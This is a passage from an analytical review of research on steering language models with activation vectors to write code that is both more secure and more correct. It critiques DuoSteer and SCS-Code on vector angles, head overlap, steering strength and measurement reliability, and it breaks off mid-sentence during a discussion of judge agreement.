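DuoSteer's results hint at what this test might find. Adding the correctness vector raises the joint score most for the flaws where the two sets of heads overlap most. The gain is zero for certificate validation (2 of 32 heads shared), 3.4 points for path traversal (4 of 32), 10.7 for code injection (16 of 64), 14.5 for cross-site scripting (10 of 32) and 50.0 for deserialization (25 of 64). Five flaws would fall into exactly this order by chance once in 120 times, but the pattern was noticed after the fact, and the steering strengths also differ between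 flaws. Still, if DuoSteer worked because it keeps the vectors apart, one would expect the opposite order.

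## Whether security and correctness are separate inside the model

Yan and Yao designed DuoSteer on the premise that security and correctness depend on different attention heads. Wendlinger and colleagues compared the two properties as directions in the residual stream, and their results made them more hopeful about improving both at once. Properties can be separate in one of these senses but not the other, since two vectors could be perpendicular at the same heads or point the same way at different heads.

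### The angle between the two vectors

To get a correctness vector, Wendlinger and colleagues took working snippets from HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval, and put a subtle bug into a copy of each by hand. They then used the same multiple-choice recipe as for security. These are the cosine similarities at layer 15:

| Model | Security: Python and C++ | Security: Python and Java | Security and correctness | Security and hallucination |
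|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Llama 2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| CodeLlama | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.19 | −0.31 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.30 | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.44 | – |

The security vectors for different programming languages are much more alike than the vectors for security and correctness, so the two properties are not a single concept inside the model. It is harder to tell whether they are related at all. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers nearly always have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, and only Llama 3.1's cosine between security and correctness falls in that range. But activations aren't spread evenly in all directions, so vectors for unrelated concepts overlap more than random ones do. Hallucination is a better baseline, and in all three models with both figures, security's cosine with hallucination is further from zero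 than its cosine with correctness. Only the security-correctness cosines for StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder look like a real connection, and those two models have no hallucination figure for comparison.

Wendlinger and colleagues found that even vectors for very different concepts resemble each other in early layers and become less similar in later ones.

Yan and Yao have a security vector and a correctness vector for each flaw at each head. They averaged the cosines over the heads with the largest causal effect on security in Llama:

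| Flaw | Top 8 heads | Top 32 heads | Top 256 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | −0.168 | −0.199 | −0.162 |
| Cross-site scripting | −0.135 | −0.121 | −0.108 |
| Unsafe deserialization | −0.164 | −0.066 | −0.003 |
| Certificate validation | +0.145 | +0.135 | +0.063 |
| Code injection | +0.161 | +0.153 | +0.148 |

At 32 heads, the cosine similarity between the security and correctness directions averages −0.02 over the five flaws. Yan and Yao also give a figure of about −0.16, but that matches only path traversal. SCS-Code reports 0.02 for Llama 3.1, so two quite different methods both find that security and correctness are close to perpendicular in this model on average. A general security vector may hide a positive relationship for some flaws and a negative one for others.

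Yan and Yao also averaged the cosine over all 1,024 heads, got values between −0.16 and +0.08, and concluded that the two directions are nearly perpendicular "throughout the representation space". An average can't establish that, because if half the heads had a cosine of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the average would be zero even though the vectors were strongly related at every head.

### What the angle does to the other aim

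If a security direction and a correctness direction each have length one and their cosine is ρ, a push along one also moves the activation ρ times as far along the other, as with the tone vectors in ORBIT. DeepSeek-Coder's cosine is 0.44, so a security push of 1 also moves the activation 0.44 toward correctness. For path traversal, the cosine is −0.2, so the same push moves the activation 0.2 away from correctness.

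That loss is easy to make up. Adding the correctness direction with a strength of 0.2 cancels it, and the total security push becomes 1 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.96. In general, cancelling the side effect leaves a security push of

$$1 - \rho^2$$

so a cosine of −0.2 costs 4% of the push, and even −0.5 would cost only 25%. Angles like those in the two tables are hardly an obstacle to adding both vectors in the same place.

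Yan and Yao think the near-perpendicular directions support their "dual design". The directions are a reason to estimate two vectors, since neither can replace the other, but not to add those vectors at different heads. When two vectors are perpendicular, adding one doesn't change the activation's component along the other, so both can be added in the same place.

DuoSteer divides each vector by the standard deviations σ before applying it to the model, which can also change the angle between the vectors. In the invented DuoSteer example, the security vector (0.2, −0.1) and the correctness vector (0.04, 0.15) have a cosine of −0.20. After division they become (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.3), with a cosine of −0.06. Yan and Yao give cosines for the undivided vectors, so the angles in use may be somewhat different.

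All of this treats correctness as a single direction. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* argues that it is one, in two Qwen2.5-Coder models. *CASS-RTL* (2026), which steers models that write hardware designs, instead uses a subspace of several directions, taken from the attention heads most sensitive to correctness. If correctness covers several perpendicular directions, the overlap of the security vector with all of them together is

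$$\sqrt{\rho_1^2 + \rho_2^2 + \dots + \rho_k^2}$$

Three cosines of 0.3 would give 0.52, so a single cosine can make the two properties look more separate than they are.

A larger doubt is whether we can learn much about steering from these natural differences between activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors that make a model carry out a particular task. Replacing the activation at the end of a bad prompt with the one from the matching good prompt had almost no effect, and neither did a steering vector scaled down to the size of that difference. Successful steering at these sites therefore did something other than restore the model's usual state. The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, and none of the tasks were secure coding. Still, if a steering vector works by moving activations to values they don't normally take,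 the angle between two natural differences is a poor guide to its side effects.

### Whether alignment helps or hurts

The two teams draw nearly opposite conclusions from their cosine similarities. Wendlinger and colleagues call the higher alignment in code models "a good signal" for improving both properties in parallel, while Yan and Yao report that a second vector helps most when the two directions are perpendicular or point slightly apart.

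If Wendlinger and colleagues are right, models with a higher cosine should gain more correctness from the security vector. Here are their cosines beside the changes on CodeGuard+, in percentage points:

| Model | Cosine | Change in pass@1 | Change in secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | +2.9 | +3.2 |
| Llama 2 | 0.09 | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| CodeLlama | 0.19 | −2.4 | +6.1 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.30 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
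| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.44 | +4.1 | +7.5 |

The cosine has a rank correlation of 0.1 with the change in pass@1 and 0.3 with the change in secure-pass@1. DeepSeek-Coder fits the idea well, as does Yu and colleagues' suggestion that buggy code is also more likely to be vulnerable. Among the other four models, though, a higher cosine mostly goes with a worse result on pass@1 (rank correlation −0.8). Llama 3.1, which has the lowest cosine, was the only model to write clearly more working code on CWEval.

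Five models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The comparison is also imperfect, because the cosines come from layer 15 while most models received the vector at layer 12 or 13. But Llama 3.1's results show that a security vector can improve correctness without pointing in the direction of correctness.

Yan and Yao's explanation gets the sign wrong when the security and correctness directions are anti-aligned. They say that when the two directions are perpendicular or anti-aligned, the correctness vector has a small component towards security, which removes further vulnerabilities. But a negative cosine means that this component points away from security. For cross-site scripting, the cosine is −0.12 and the correctness strength is 3, so with vectors of length one, adding the correctness vector moves the activation 0.36 away from security. Yet adding it lowered the vulnerability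 rate from 17.6% to 3.9%. The part of the correctness vector perpendicular to the security direction must have removed those seven vulnerabilities.

They also say that where the directions are co-aligned, the correctness vector mostly overlaps the security vector and so adds little. But the cosine for certificate validation is 0.135, which means more than 98% of the correctness vector's squared length lies outside the security direction.

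The results for the five flaws don't settle the question. Yan and Yao count four of the five as fitting their account, which predicts extra security gains for path traversal, cross-site scripting and deserialization. Only the last two improved. If two of the five flaws had improved at random, both would have been among the predicted three 30% of the time. Yan and Yao also measured the cosines at the heads that matter most for security, while DuoSteer adds the correctness vector at the heads that matter most for correctness, and only some heads are in both groups.

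The same cosines are better suited to predicting how the security vector affects correctness. That vector is added at those heads, so it should reduce correctness more where the cosine is more negative. Four of the five flaws fit this prediction. With the security vector alone, correctness fell by 18.6 points for path traversal, 11.8 for cross-site scripting and 3.9 for deserialization, and rose by 19.6 for certificate validation, exactly in the order of the cosines. Code injection doesn't fit, since it has the highest cosine but lost 15.7 points. I would not put much weight on five flaws either way, but someone could easily test the prediction on more.

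### Security by another route

Yan and Yao also compared the security vector with the effect of a prompt that lists the pitfalls to avoid. For each flaw, they took the head with the largest causal effect and measured how the prompt changed its average output, counting only tasks where the prompt turned a vulnerable answer into a secure one. The output changed by about 0.13, compared with about 0.02 of ordinary variation between prompts. But the change was almost perpendicular to the security vector, with a cosine within 0.02 of zero for every flaw.

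A model can therefore write more secure code without that head's output moving along the security vector. The measurement covers only one head per flaw, so the hint may still shift activations along the security direction elsewhere in the model. The cosines are also oddly close to zero. Five random pairs of 128-dimensional vectors would all come that close only about twice in 10,000 tries, and the paper doesn't explain why these do.

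If the result holds, the security vector's effect on nearby parts of the model may explain only part of the loss of correctness. Hints also lowered correctness for all five flaws, even though they moved the activations in a different direction. Perhaps secure code is harder to write. A function that checks whether a file path stays inside a folder can fail in more ways than one that just opens the file. Similarly, Yan and Yao suspect that for certificate validation, hints lead the model to attempt defensive code and get it wrong. In that case, some of the trade-off would remain even if security and correctness used entirely separate parts of the model.

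### Where the model holds the information

Angles between vectors don't show which parts of the model influence the code. Yan and Yao looked for those parts with linear probes and head knockouts.

The layer probes were 71–87% accurate and did best between layers 9 and 11 for four flaws and at the last layer for certificate validation. Single heads varied much more. 960 of the 1,024 heads reached 65% accuracy for certificate validation, but none did for path traversal, even though the layer probes worked well for it. Information about path traversal is probably spread over many heads or comes from the MLPs, which would make it a bad candidate for steering at a few selected heads.

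A probe can detect a concept accurately and still give a poor direction for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary probes partly rely on directions that predict a concept well but have little effect on later computation. Restricting the probes to directions with a large downstream effect made them much better for steering, and they still detected the concepts almost as well. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this gap between detection and steering back to 2023 experiments on truthfulness, in which the difference in mean activations steered a model better than the weights of a trained classifier.

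### Ranking heads by their effect

A knockout measures a head's influence directly by setting the head's output to zero and recording how much the margin between a secure and a vulnerable program changes. The margin is the difference between the two programs' average log-probabilities per token. A head that raises both averages by the same amount therefore has a causal effect of zero on this measure, even if it is important for writing code in general.

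Averaging over tokens can understate a head's effect on security when the security of a program depends on one choice. Suppose both versions of a program have 200 tokens, and zeroing a head lowers the probability of `json` at the deciding token from 60% to 40% and raises that of `pickle` from 40% to 60%. `pickle` is now the more likely choice, but the margin changes by only 0.004. Suppose zeroing another head makes every token of the vulnerable program 1% more likely, perhaps because that program has a slightly different style. The margin changes by 0.01, so the second head ranks higher. Such differences in style are quite likely, because many of the vulnerable programs in the knockouts came from prompts with instructions to include a flaw.

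The rank correlations between a head's probe accuracy and its causal effect were close to zero for all five flaws, ranging from −0.072 to +0.023. Yan and Yao add that the most influential head for each flaw ranked between 64th and 249th of 256 by probe accuracy. This adds little evidence, because all five heads would rank 64th or lower about a quarter of the time if the two rankings were unrelated.

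Noise could explain part of the missing correlation. For certificate validation, the held-out fifth of the data is about 160 programs, so each head's measured accuracy has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. Nearly all heads exceed 65% accuracy on that task, so the order among the best 256 is partly luck. The comparison also excludes the 768 heads with the least accurate probes, and a correlation usually looks weaker over a narrower range. The steering results are mixed too, since heads chosen by probe accuracy did far worse than heads chosen by causal effect for cross-site scripting but nearly as well for deserialization.

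Yan and Yao used probe accuracy to choose which 256 heads to knock out in DuoSteer. If probe accuracy really is unrelated to influence, as they found, the other 768 heads should contain about three quarters of the most influential ones, and nobody has tested those 768.

### Whether the two sets of heads are disjoint

Yan and Yao justify adding two vectors at different heads by writing that the heads for security and for correctness are "largely disjoint". Most heads in each set are absent from the other, but two small sets drawn at random from a large pool would also share few heads, so the overlap needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance.

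If both sets contain $k$ heads from the same pool of $N$, chance alone gives an average overlap of

$$\frac{k^2}{N}$$

For security, the pool is the 256 heads with the most accurate probes. Yan and Yao don't say which pool they used for correctness. The table gives the expected overlap for two cases, one where the correctness ranking comes from the same 256 heads and one where it covers all 1,024.

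| Flaw | Heads in each set | Shared heads | Chance, same 256 | Chance, all 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate validation | 32 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Path traversal | 32 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 32 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Code injection | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64 | 25 | 16 | 4 |

With the same 256 heads as the baseline, path traversal and code injection each share exactly as many heads with correctness as chance predicts. Certificate validation shares fewer, but an overlap of two or fewer would happen by chance about 20% of the time. Cross-site scripting and deserialization share clearly more, and each result would happen by chance well under 1% of the time. With all 1,024 heads as the baseline, every flaw shares more heads with correctness than chance predicts. Neither baseline suggests that security and correctness overlap less than they would by chance.

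For code injection, an appendix to the paper lists the best setting as 64 security heads and 128 correctness heads. If the 16 shared heads come from that setting, and both sets were drawn from a common pool of 256, the overlap is half the 32 heads expected by chance and would be evidence of separation. The main text describes the sets as equal in size, so this reading is less likely.

The extra overlap for the other two flaws doesn't prove a shared mechanism either. Some heads matter for almost any text, and zeroing one of them disturbs every log-probability, which tends to produce large margins of both kinds. Such heads could rank highly for both security and correctness without being specific to either.

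### What single knockouts leave open

Setting a head's output to zero can change it much more than steering would. Suppose the head's average output is (2.1, 1.0) on secure programs and (1.9, 1.0) on vulnerable ones. Setting the output to zero moves it by more than 2, so the knockout mostly measures the effect of removing what the two averages share. A steering vector built from the difference between the averages is only (0.2, 0), and adding it might have a quite different effect.

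Removing heads in pairs would reveal some of the heads that compensate for each other. But with 256 heads, Yan and Yao would have had to test 32,640 pairs for each flaw, so they had good reason not to try.

Using fixed programs also hides the effect of a head that changes an early choice and so leads to a completely different program. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steers models on arithmetic problems. It uses newly generated answers for every steering test and counts the problems that steering improves separately from those it makes worse.

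### Crossing the measurements

Comparing two lists of heads is an indirect test of whether security and correctness are separate. A direct test would knock out the security heads and measure correctness, then knock out the correctness heads and measure security.

The four versions of `load` show which programs to compare. For the security margin, both programs should work, as with `json.loads` and the plain `pickle.loads`. For the correctness margin, both should be secure, as with `json.loads` and the empty function. The possible results would mean quite different things:

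| Knocking out security heads | Knocking out correctness heads | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| lowers only the security margin | lowers only the correctness margin | separate mechanisms, so two placements make sense |
| lowers both | lowers both | shared heads, or damage to coding in general |
| lowers both | lowers only the correctness margin | secure code relies on heads that correctness also needs |
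| lowers security, raises correctness | lowers correctness, raises security | a real conflict between the two aims |

As the second row shows, the test needs a control because a knockout might stop the model from writing code, as Tahimic and Cheng's weight edit did to Gemma. A suitable control would be to knock out an equal number of other heads, chosen so that removing them damages ordinary code as much as the original knockout does.

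Yan and Yao already have both kinds of pairs, though they would still need to check that the programs in each security pair work. The fixed-text version of this test would therefore need little new data. In the most important version, the model would write new programs with each set of heads removed, and researchers would run unit tests and security checks on them.

The steering results already give a rough answer. Applying the security vector at its own heads changed correctness for all five flaws, and applying the correctness vector removed many vulnerabilities for two of them. But these effects can't show that security and correctness normally share mechanisms, because adding a vector can disturb a mechanism that the chosen heads have no part in.

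*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent whether their answers are correct, uses three methods. Steering tests whether a direction has an effect. Erasing the direction tests whether it is necessary. Swapping a few dimensions between a correct and an incorrect example shows how few dimensions can produce the effect. The swap would be especially useful here. If exchanging the security dimensions between two runs changed `pickle` to `json` without changing the pass rate, that would be much stronger evidence of separation than any cosine similarity.

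### Patching instead of zeroing

A better way to choose the heads exists for other behaviours. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) start with pairs of prompts that lead to contrasting long answers, such as one in verse and one in prose. They use activation patching to copy a head's output from one prompt to the other, and measure how much more likely the contrasting answer becomes. They then steer the heads with the largest effect.

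The method was tested on refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models. When only a few heads were steered, it worked better than choosing heads by probe accuracy. It was designed for behaviours spread over a whole answer, so it seems to suit code better than methods based on one token. Refusal can be much simpler. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* describes it as a yes-or-no choice that the model makes at its first token and that a single direction can control.

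Nobody has yet used generative causal mediation to compare security with correctness in code, and the contrasting prompts would be hard to choose. Requests for verse and prose are naturally different, but one ordinary coding prompt can lead to both secure and vulnerable programs. A second prompt that asks for a flaw would create the contrast, but the method might then find heads that respond to that request, and these may not be the heads that make a model choose `pickle` when nobody has mentioned security.

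Researchers could instead patch between two programs written for the same prompt. The tokens would have to line up, so only pairs with very small edits would work. Based on its labels, CodeSec-Pairs has about 330 such pairs, from 24 for code injection to almost 130 for cross-site scripting. That is probably enough to try the method on one or two types of flaw. Correctness would need its own set of small edits, and the hand-made bugs that Wendlinger and colleagues put into HumanEval-X would be a good place to start.

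## How steering strength changes the result

Even a good vector in the right place can do harm if α is too large. Wendlinger and colleagues used α = 1 in their main experiments, but with Llama 3.1 they also ran CodeGuard+ at every whole number from −3 to 3. The figures are percentages:

| α | pass@1 | secure@1-pass | secure-pass@1 | SVEN security rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.27 | 59.94 | 48.35 | 67.42 |
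| 2 | 77.48 | 62.16 | 52.04 | 66.95 |
| 1 | 78.79 | 61.94 | 52.91 | 66.52 |
| 0 | 75.24 | 61.55 | 49.32 | 65.17 |
| −1 | 76.41 | 60.54 | 50.58 | 65.19 |
| −2 | 76.31 | 58.22 | 47.57 | 62.67 |
| −3 | 73.11 | 57.75 | 45.53 | 62.67 |

(The unsteered row differs slightly from the main results, where pass@1 was 75.9 and secure-pass@1 was 49.7.)

As α increases from 1 to 3, pass@1 falls by 4.5 points and secure-pass@1 by 4.6, which eliminates the whole gain from steering. But the security rate keeps rising, so anyone who measured only that rate would conclude that stronger steering is better.

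In a rough calculation, the extra security at α = 3 comes from programs that fail. The calculation assumes that all the rates describe the same 1,000 programs, although the security rate actually leaves out duplicates and programs that don't compile. Between α = 1 and α = 3, the secure share falls from 67% (529 of 788) to 65% (484 of 743) among working programs and rises from 64% (136 of 212) to 74% (191 of 257) among failing ones. Wendlinger and colleagues sum up the problem as "the most secure code is the one that does nothing". They don't show what the failing programs at α = 3 look like, but comments and empty functions would have this effect.

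### Why a stronger push can undo the gain

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what α does to a difference-in-means vector in a simplified language model. Each token $z$ has a score $M(z)$, which is its average log-probability after examples with the target property minus the same average after examples without it. Their assumptions imply that steering changes the token's probability from $p_0(z)$ to

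$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

As the steering strength α grows, a token becomes more likely as long as its score is above the average score, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. That average also rises with α, so it overtakes the scores of more and more tokens. The probability of most tokens therefore rises and then falls, while only the tokens with the highest score keep becoming more likely.

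Suppose a model is about to write `pickle`, `json` or the `#` that opens a comment. In this invented case the scores are 0, 1 and 2, because comments are especially common in the secure examples:

| α | `pickle` | `json` | `#` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 1 | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| 2 | 13% | 62% | 24% |
| 3 | 4% | 47% | 49% |
| 5 | 0% | 11% | 89% |

The vulnerable option shrinks with each increase in steering strength, so the code looks more and more secure. The working option peaks at about α = 1.7, after which the comment gradually replaces it.

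The best strength also depends on the prompt, so using a single α for every prompt is a compromise. If the model had started at 94% for `pickle`, 5% for `json` and 1% for `#`, no strength would raise `json` above 21%, so it would never be the most likely choice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests such variation may be one reason steering is unreliable.

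Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Near α = 0, steering raises cross-entropy in proportion to the square of α, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the increase, whereas the intended effect at first grows only in proportion to α. They conclude that steering always degrades general performance. Llama's higher pass@1 at α = 1 doesn't contradict this, because their proof assumes a model that already matches its training data perfectly, and matching that data differs from passing unit tests. Their experiments on eleven models support the predicted curves, but they tested concepts such as joy and evil in ordinary text, so the results don't show which strength is best for code.

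Xu, Wu and colleagues (*Why Steering Works*, 2026) found similar curves in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The preference for the target concept first rose in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while the model's ability to give a coherent, relevant answer peaked near zero strength. Small changes to the model's weights produced the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to steering vectors. They think this happens because activations normally stay within a limited region, and later layers can't process an activation pushed far outside it.

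Xu and colleagues assume that the target concept and answer quality are independent, so steering lowers quality only by moving activations out of this region. This assumption is doubtful for code, because a security vector may also point towards or away from correctness. With a small α, correctness could therefore rise or fall depending on the vector. With a large enough α in either direction, it should fall for any vector, as Llama's pass@1 does at both 3 and −3.

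A better vector might allow stronger steering. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that typically only 1–5% of a difference-in-means vector's squared length (10–22% of its length) lies along the directions that cause the breakdown, so removing this part would leave most of the vector intact. Scaling the steered activation back to its original length is less promising. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), keeping the length fixed at high strength can make the text much worse, and letting it grow a little helps.

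### Why α means something different in each paper

The three main code-steering methods multiply α by different things. Take the difference-in-means vector (3, −1) from the first example of steering, and suppose that the two numbers have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5:

| Method | What α multiplies | Change at α = 1 | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCS-Code | the raw difference | (3, −1) | 3.16 |
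| DuoSteer | the difference divided by the standard deviations | (1.5, −2) | 2.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder | a feature direction of length one | (0.95, −0.32) | 1.00 |

(The last row assumes a feature that happens to point the same way as the raw difference.)

No conversion factor would make the first two equivalent, because dividing by the standard deviations also turns the vector, here by about 35 degrees.

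The size of DuoSteer's total change also depends on how many heads it steers. If the vectors at all heads had the same length, the total change would grow with the square root of the number of heads. The security vector's best setting for unsafe deserialization (64 heads, α = 3) would then produce about 85% as much total change as its best setting for path traversal (32 heads, α = 5), although α is only 60% as large.

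Even within one method, the same steering strength α can have very different effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that a sparse-autoencoder feature with no similar neighbours needs a larger α than one whose neighbours promote the same behaviour, because steering a feature also partly activates its neighbours.

### When the output breaks down

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that at extreme strengths, a model's output depends only on the steering vector, not the prompt. A transformer rescales the residual stream before it chooses a token, so if the steering vector is much longer than everything else in the stream, the rest has almost no effect after rescaling. This would make the model repeat the same few tokens regardless of the task. Wendlinger and colleagues saw such repetition in early experiments and often had to choose tokens more randomly to counter it.

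Yan and Yao describe a similar breakdown with the joint vector but give two accounts of how widespread it is. In the introduction, they report that the vector collapses on three of the five flaws at moderate to high strength. In the appendix, they report that it collapses on all five when α is above 3, with the model producing empty strings, repeated tokens or text that isn't code. They tested strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, so "above 3" presumably means 5 and 10. The joint vector's best scores, which were poor, must then come from a strength of 3 or less.

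The plain security vector, by contrast, did best at α = 5 for three of the five flaws. This may not count against merging the two aims, because the joint vector contains both a security difference and a correctness difference and is therefore probably longer. If the two differences were perpendicular and equally long, the joint vector would be 1.41 times as long as either, and α = 5 would push about as far as α = 7 does with a plain vector. Yan and Yao would need to give the vectors equal lengths to find out whether the joint one breaks down at a lower strength.

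Tahimic and Cheng steered Gemma at a strength of 29 with the feature meant to correct code and 287 with another meant to break it. At 287, the model answered a request for the volume of a sphere with a string of eights, and the tokens this second feature promotes most are mainly versions of the word "eight". The control feature also did substantial damage at that strength, so broken code at 287 is not evidence that the second feature represents incorrectness.

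They found both strengths by testing values at intervals of 10 and then narrowing down the best range. They chose the larger one to break the most correct programs while keeping the code similar to the original, and the smaller one, 29, to repair the largest share of wrong programs. They set aside a tenth of the benchmark for this search, roughly 97 problems. Gemma would get about 68 of these wrong, and at the repair rate they later measured, steering would fix only about three of those 68. One repair more or less could therefore have changed the choice of 29.

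### Pushing towards insecure code

Wendlinger and colleagues conclude from their multiple-choice test that models are easier to steer towards vulnerable code than towards secure code. Part of the difference could come from how often the model picked the secure answer before steering. If it had done so in 80 of 100 questions, flipping a quarter of each kind of answer would create 20 new insecure answers and only 5 new secure ones.

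Their results on newly written code are mixed. The table shows the change in percentage points from the unsteered model on CodeGuard+:

| Model | Security of working programs: α = 1 | Security of working programs: α = −1 | SVEN security rate: α = 1 | SVEN security rate: α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | +4.3 | +1.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +1.3 | −0.1 |
| Mistral | +3.5 | −3.5 | +2.3 | −6.9 |
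| DeepSeek-Coder | +5.0 | −3.5 | +6.9 | −7.4 |
| CodeLlama | +5.4 | −4.0 | +2.8 | −7.9 |
| StarCoder2 | +4.7 | −5.3 | +2.8 | −5.9 |

On the SVEN security rate, Mistral, CodeLlama and StarCoder2 are clearly easier to steer towards vulnerable code than towards secure code. Among working programs, though, steering has about the same effect in both directions, and in CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder it has slightly more effect towards security. The asymmetry may therefore not matter much for code that a developer would use, although it could grow at higher strengths. For Llama 3.1, the secure share of working programs falls by 3.8 points at α = −3 and never rises by more than 0.6 points at any positive strength.

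### Choosing a strength

SCS-Code uses α = 1 for every model, and Wendlinger and colleagues say they did no heavy tuning. This makes their CWEval results a fair test of that setting. But α = 1 may suit some models better than others, which is hard to check because they published results for the full range of strengths only for Llama 3.1.

Because DuoSteer's main results come from settings tuned on the test questions, Yan and Yao repeated the selection for Llama using 100 held-out pairs per flaw. The table gives the joint score on the test questions, with the security strength before the correctness strength:

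| Flaw | Unsteered | Chosen on held-out pairs | Chosen on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 48.9 | 42.0 (5 and 2) | 43.0 (5 and 3) |
| Cross-site scripting | 40.7 | 75.9 (3 and 2) | 79.1 (2 and 3) |
| Code injection | 12.5 | 13.4 (2 and 5) | 17.2 (2 and 1) |
| Certificate validation | 38.8 | 49.8 (1 and 1) | 56.0 (5 and 3) |
| Unsafe deserialization | 20.8 | 94.1 (3 and 5) | 94.1 (3 and 5) |

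DuoSteer still beats the unsteered model on four of the five flaws, but the gain for code injection is only 0.9 points, which a single extra correct program would produce. DuoSteer's average joint score is 55.0 with held-out selection and 57.9 with selection on the test questions, compared with 32.3 without steering. Tuning on the test questions therefore explains only a small part of the overall gain.

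Leaving out deserialization matters more for the comparison with a single vector. DuoSteer then averages 45.3 with held-out selection, while the security vector at one layer averages 43.8. The single-layer result still benefits from tuning on the test questions, and Yan and Yao don't report a held-out version of it. The second vector may therefore add very little outside deserialization.

The chosen strengths also vary a lot. For code injection, the correctness vector is stronger than the security vector when the strengths are chosen on the held-out pairs, but weaker when they are chosen on the test questions. Deserialization is the only flaw for which Llama and Qwen have the same best strengths. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search for each model and each flaw.

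Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a simpler search in two steps. They would first find the largest strength at which the output hasn't broken down, and then choose the strength below that limit that increases the target property most without exceeding a fixed loss of quality. For code, the selected strength depends on how one defines quality and the target. In Llama's results, maximising the security rate alone would select α = 3. Requiring pass@1 to stay at or above its unsteered level would select α = 2, and maximising secure-pass@1 would select α = 1.

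## How far the measured gains can be trusted

The static analysers that check security and the GPT-4.1 judge that checks DuoSteer's correctness both make mistakes, and the DuoSteer tests had only 51 to 70 questions per flaw. Some of the reported gains are too large for these problems to explain, but several aren't.

### What static analysers miss

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) includes results for 42 hand-checked programs written by Mistral after SVEN training. Of these, 21 were vulnerable. CodeQL found two of the vulnerable programs and raised no false alarms. Two other analysers, Bandit and Bearer, found three and nine. Two large language models found nearly all of them, but one also flagged 18 of the 21 secure programs and the other flagged all 21.

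Dai and colleagues found that CodeQL passed nearly everything on tasks from SecCodePLT, the benchmark that Yan and Yao used for DuoSteer. CodeQL probably does better at detecting DuoSteer's five flaws, because Yan and Yao chose flaws for which it has validated rules. In their tests, it flagged an average of 42% of Llama's answers without steering.

Missed flaws distort a comparison most when steering changes how many of them the analyser misses. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are vulnerable and an analyser catches 30, so V is 30%. If steering leaves all 60 vulnerable but changes how they are written, the analyser might catch only 12. V would then fall to 12% without any program becoming safer. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a CodeQL rule that could produce this effect. The rule looks for flawed web-address checks that use a few common string operations. It misses slightly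 different checks with the same flaw, and it flags one check that is secure.

DuoSteer is especially exposed to this problem because CodeQL also labelled the programs behind its security vector. Any vulnerable program that CodeQL missed counted as secure, so the vector may point partly towards flaws CodeQL can't detect. Running a second analyser on the existing outputs would be an easy check.

CWEval's security tests run each program on attack inputs and, for some flaws, also set a time limit or check for invalid memory access. Each of the 119 tasks comes with a secure solution that passes every test and a working but vulnerable one that fails the security test, which confirms that the flaw is real and avoidable. A program that passes may still be open to an attack that nobody tested, but writing the same flaw in a different style won't help a program pass.

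The two kinds of check may disagree about HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), where an attacker's text adds headers to a web server's reply. On CodeGuard+, the static analysers passed all ten programs that steered Llama wrote for each such task. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 32 models it tested on CWEval wrote code with this flaw, even though the smallest model of known size has 27 billion parameters. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the analysers missed anything. Still, I would trust SCS-Code's gains of 1.1 to 3.3 points of secure-pass@1 on CWEval more than its larger gains on CodeGuard+.

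### Secure code that no longer works

Earlier methods for generating secure code score much lower when the same program has to pass both security and functional tests. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) required programs to pass functional tests and several security analysers. Compared with using CodeQL alone, this reduced the share of acceptable programs from 54.6% to 10.2% for SafeCoder and from 66.3% to 7.0% for SVEN. Between 37% and 60% of outputs didn't work, and the analysers were especially likely to classify those as secure.

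Dai and colleagues examined individual programs. Their figures imply that DeepSeek-Coder wrote working but vulnerable code for 146 tasks in BigCodeBench, a general Python benchmark. With SVEN, 69 of the 146 programs were counted as secure but no longer worked. In three quarters of those 69, the model had left out the vulnerable part.

Neither study tested steering. Both steering teams measured correctness on the same programs as security, so their results can't completely hide this kind of failure. That doesn't establish how well they measured correctness.

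### The judge and the unit tests

To validate GPT-4.1 as a judge of correctness, one of DuoSteer's two authors labelled 500 programs by hand, 100 for each flaw. The judge agreed on 467 of them, or 93.4%. Cohen's κ corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

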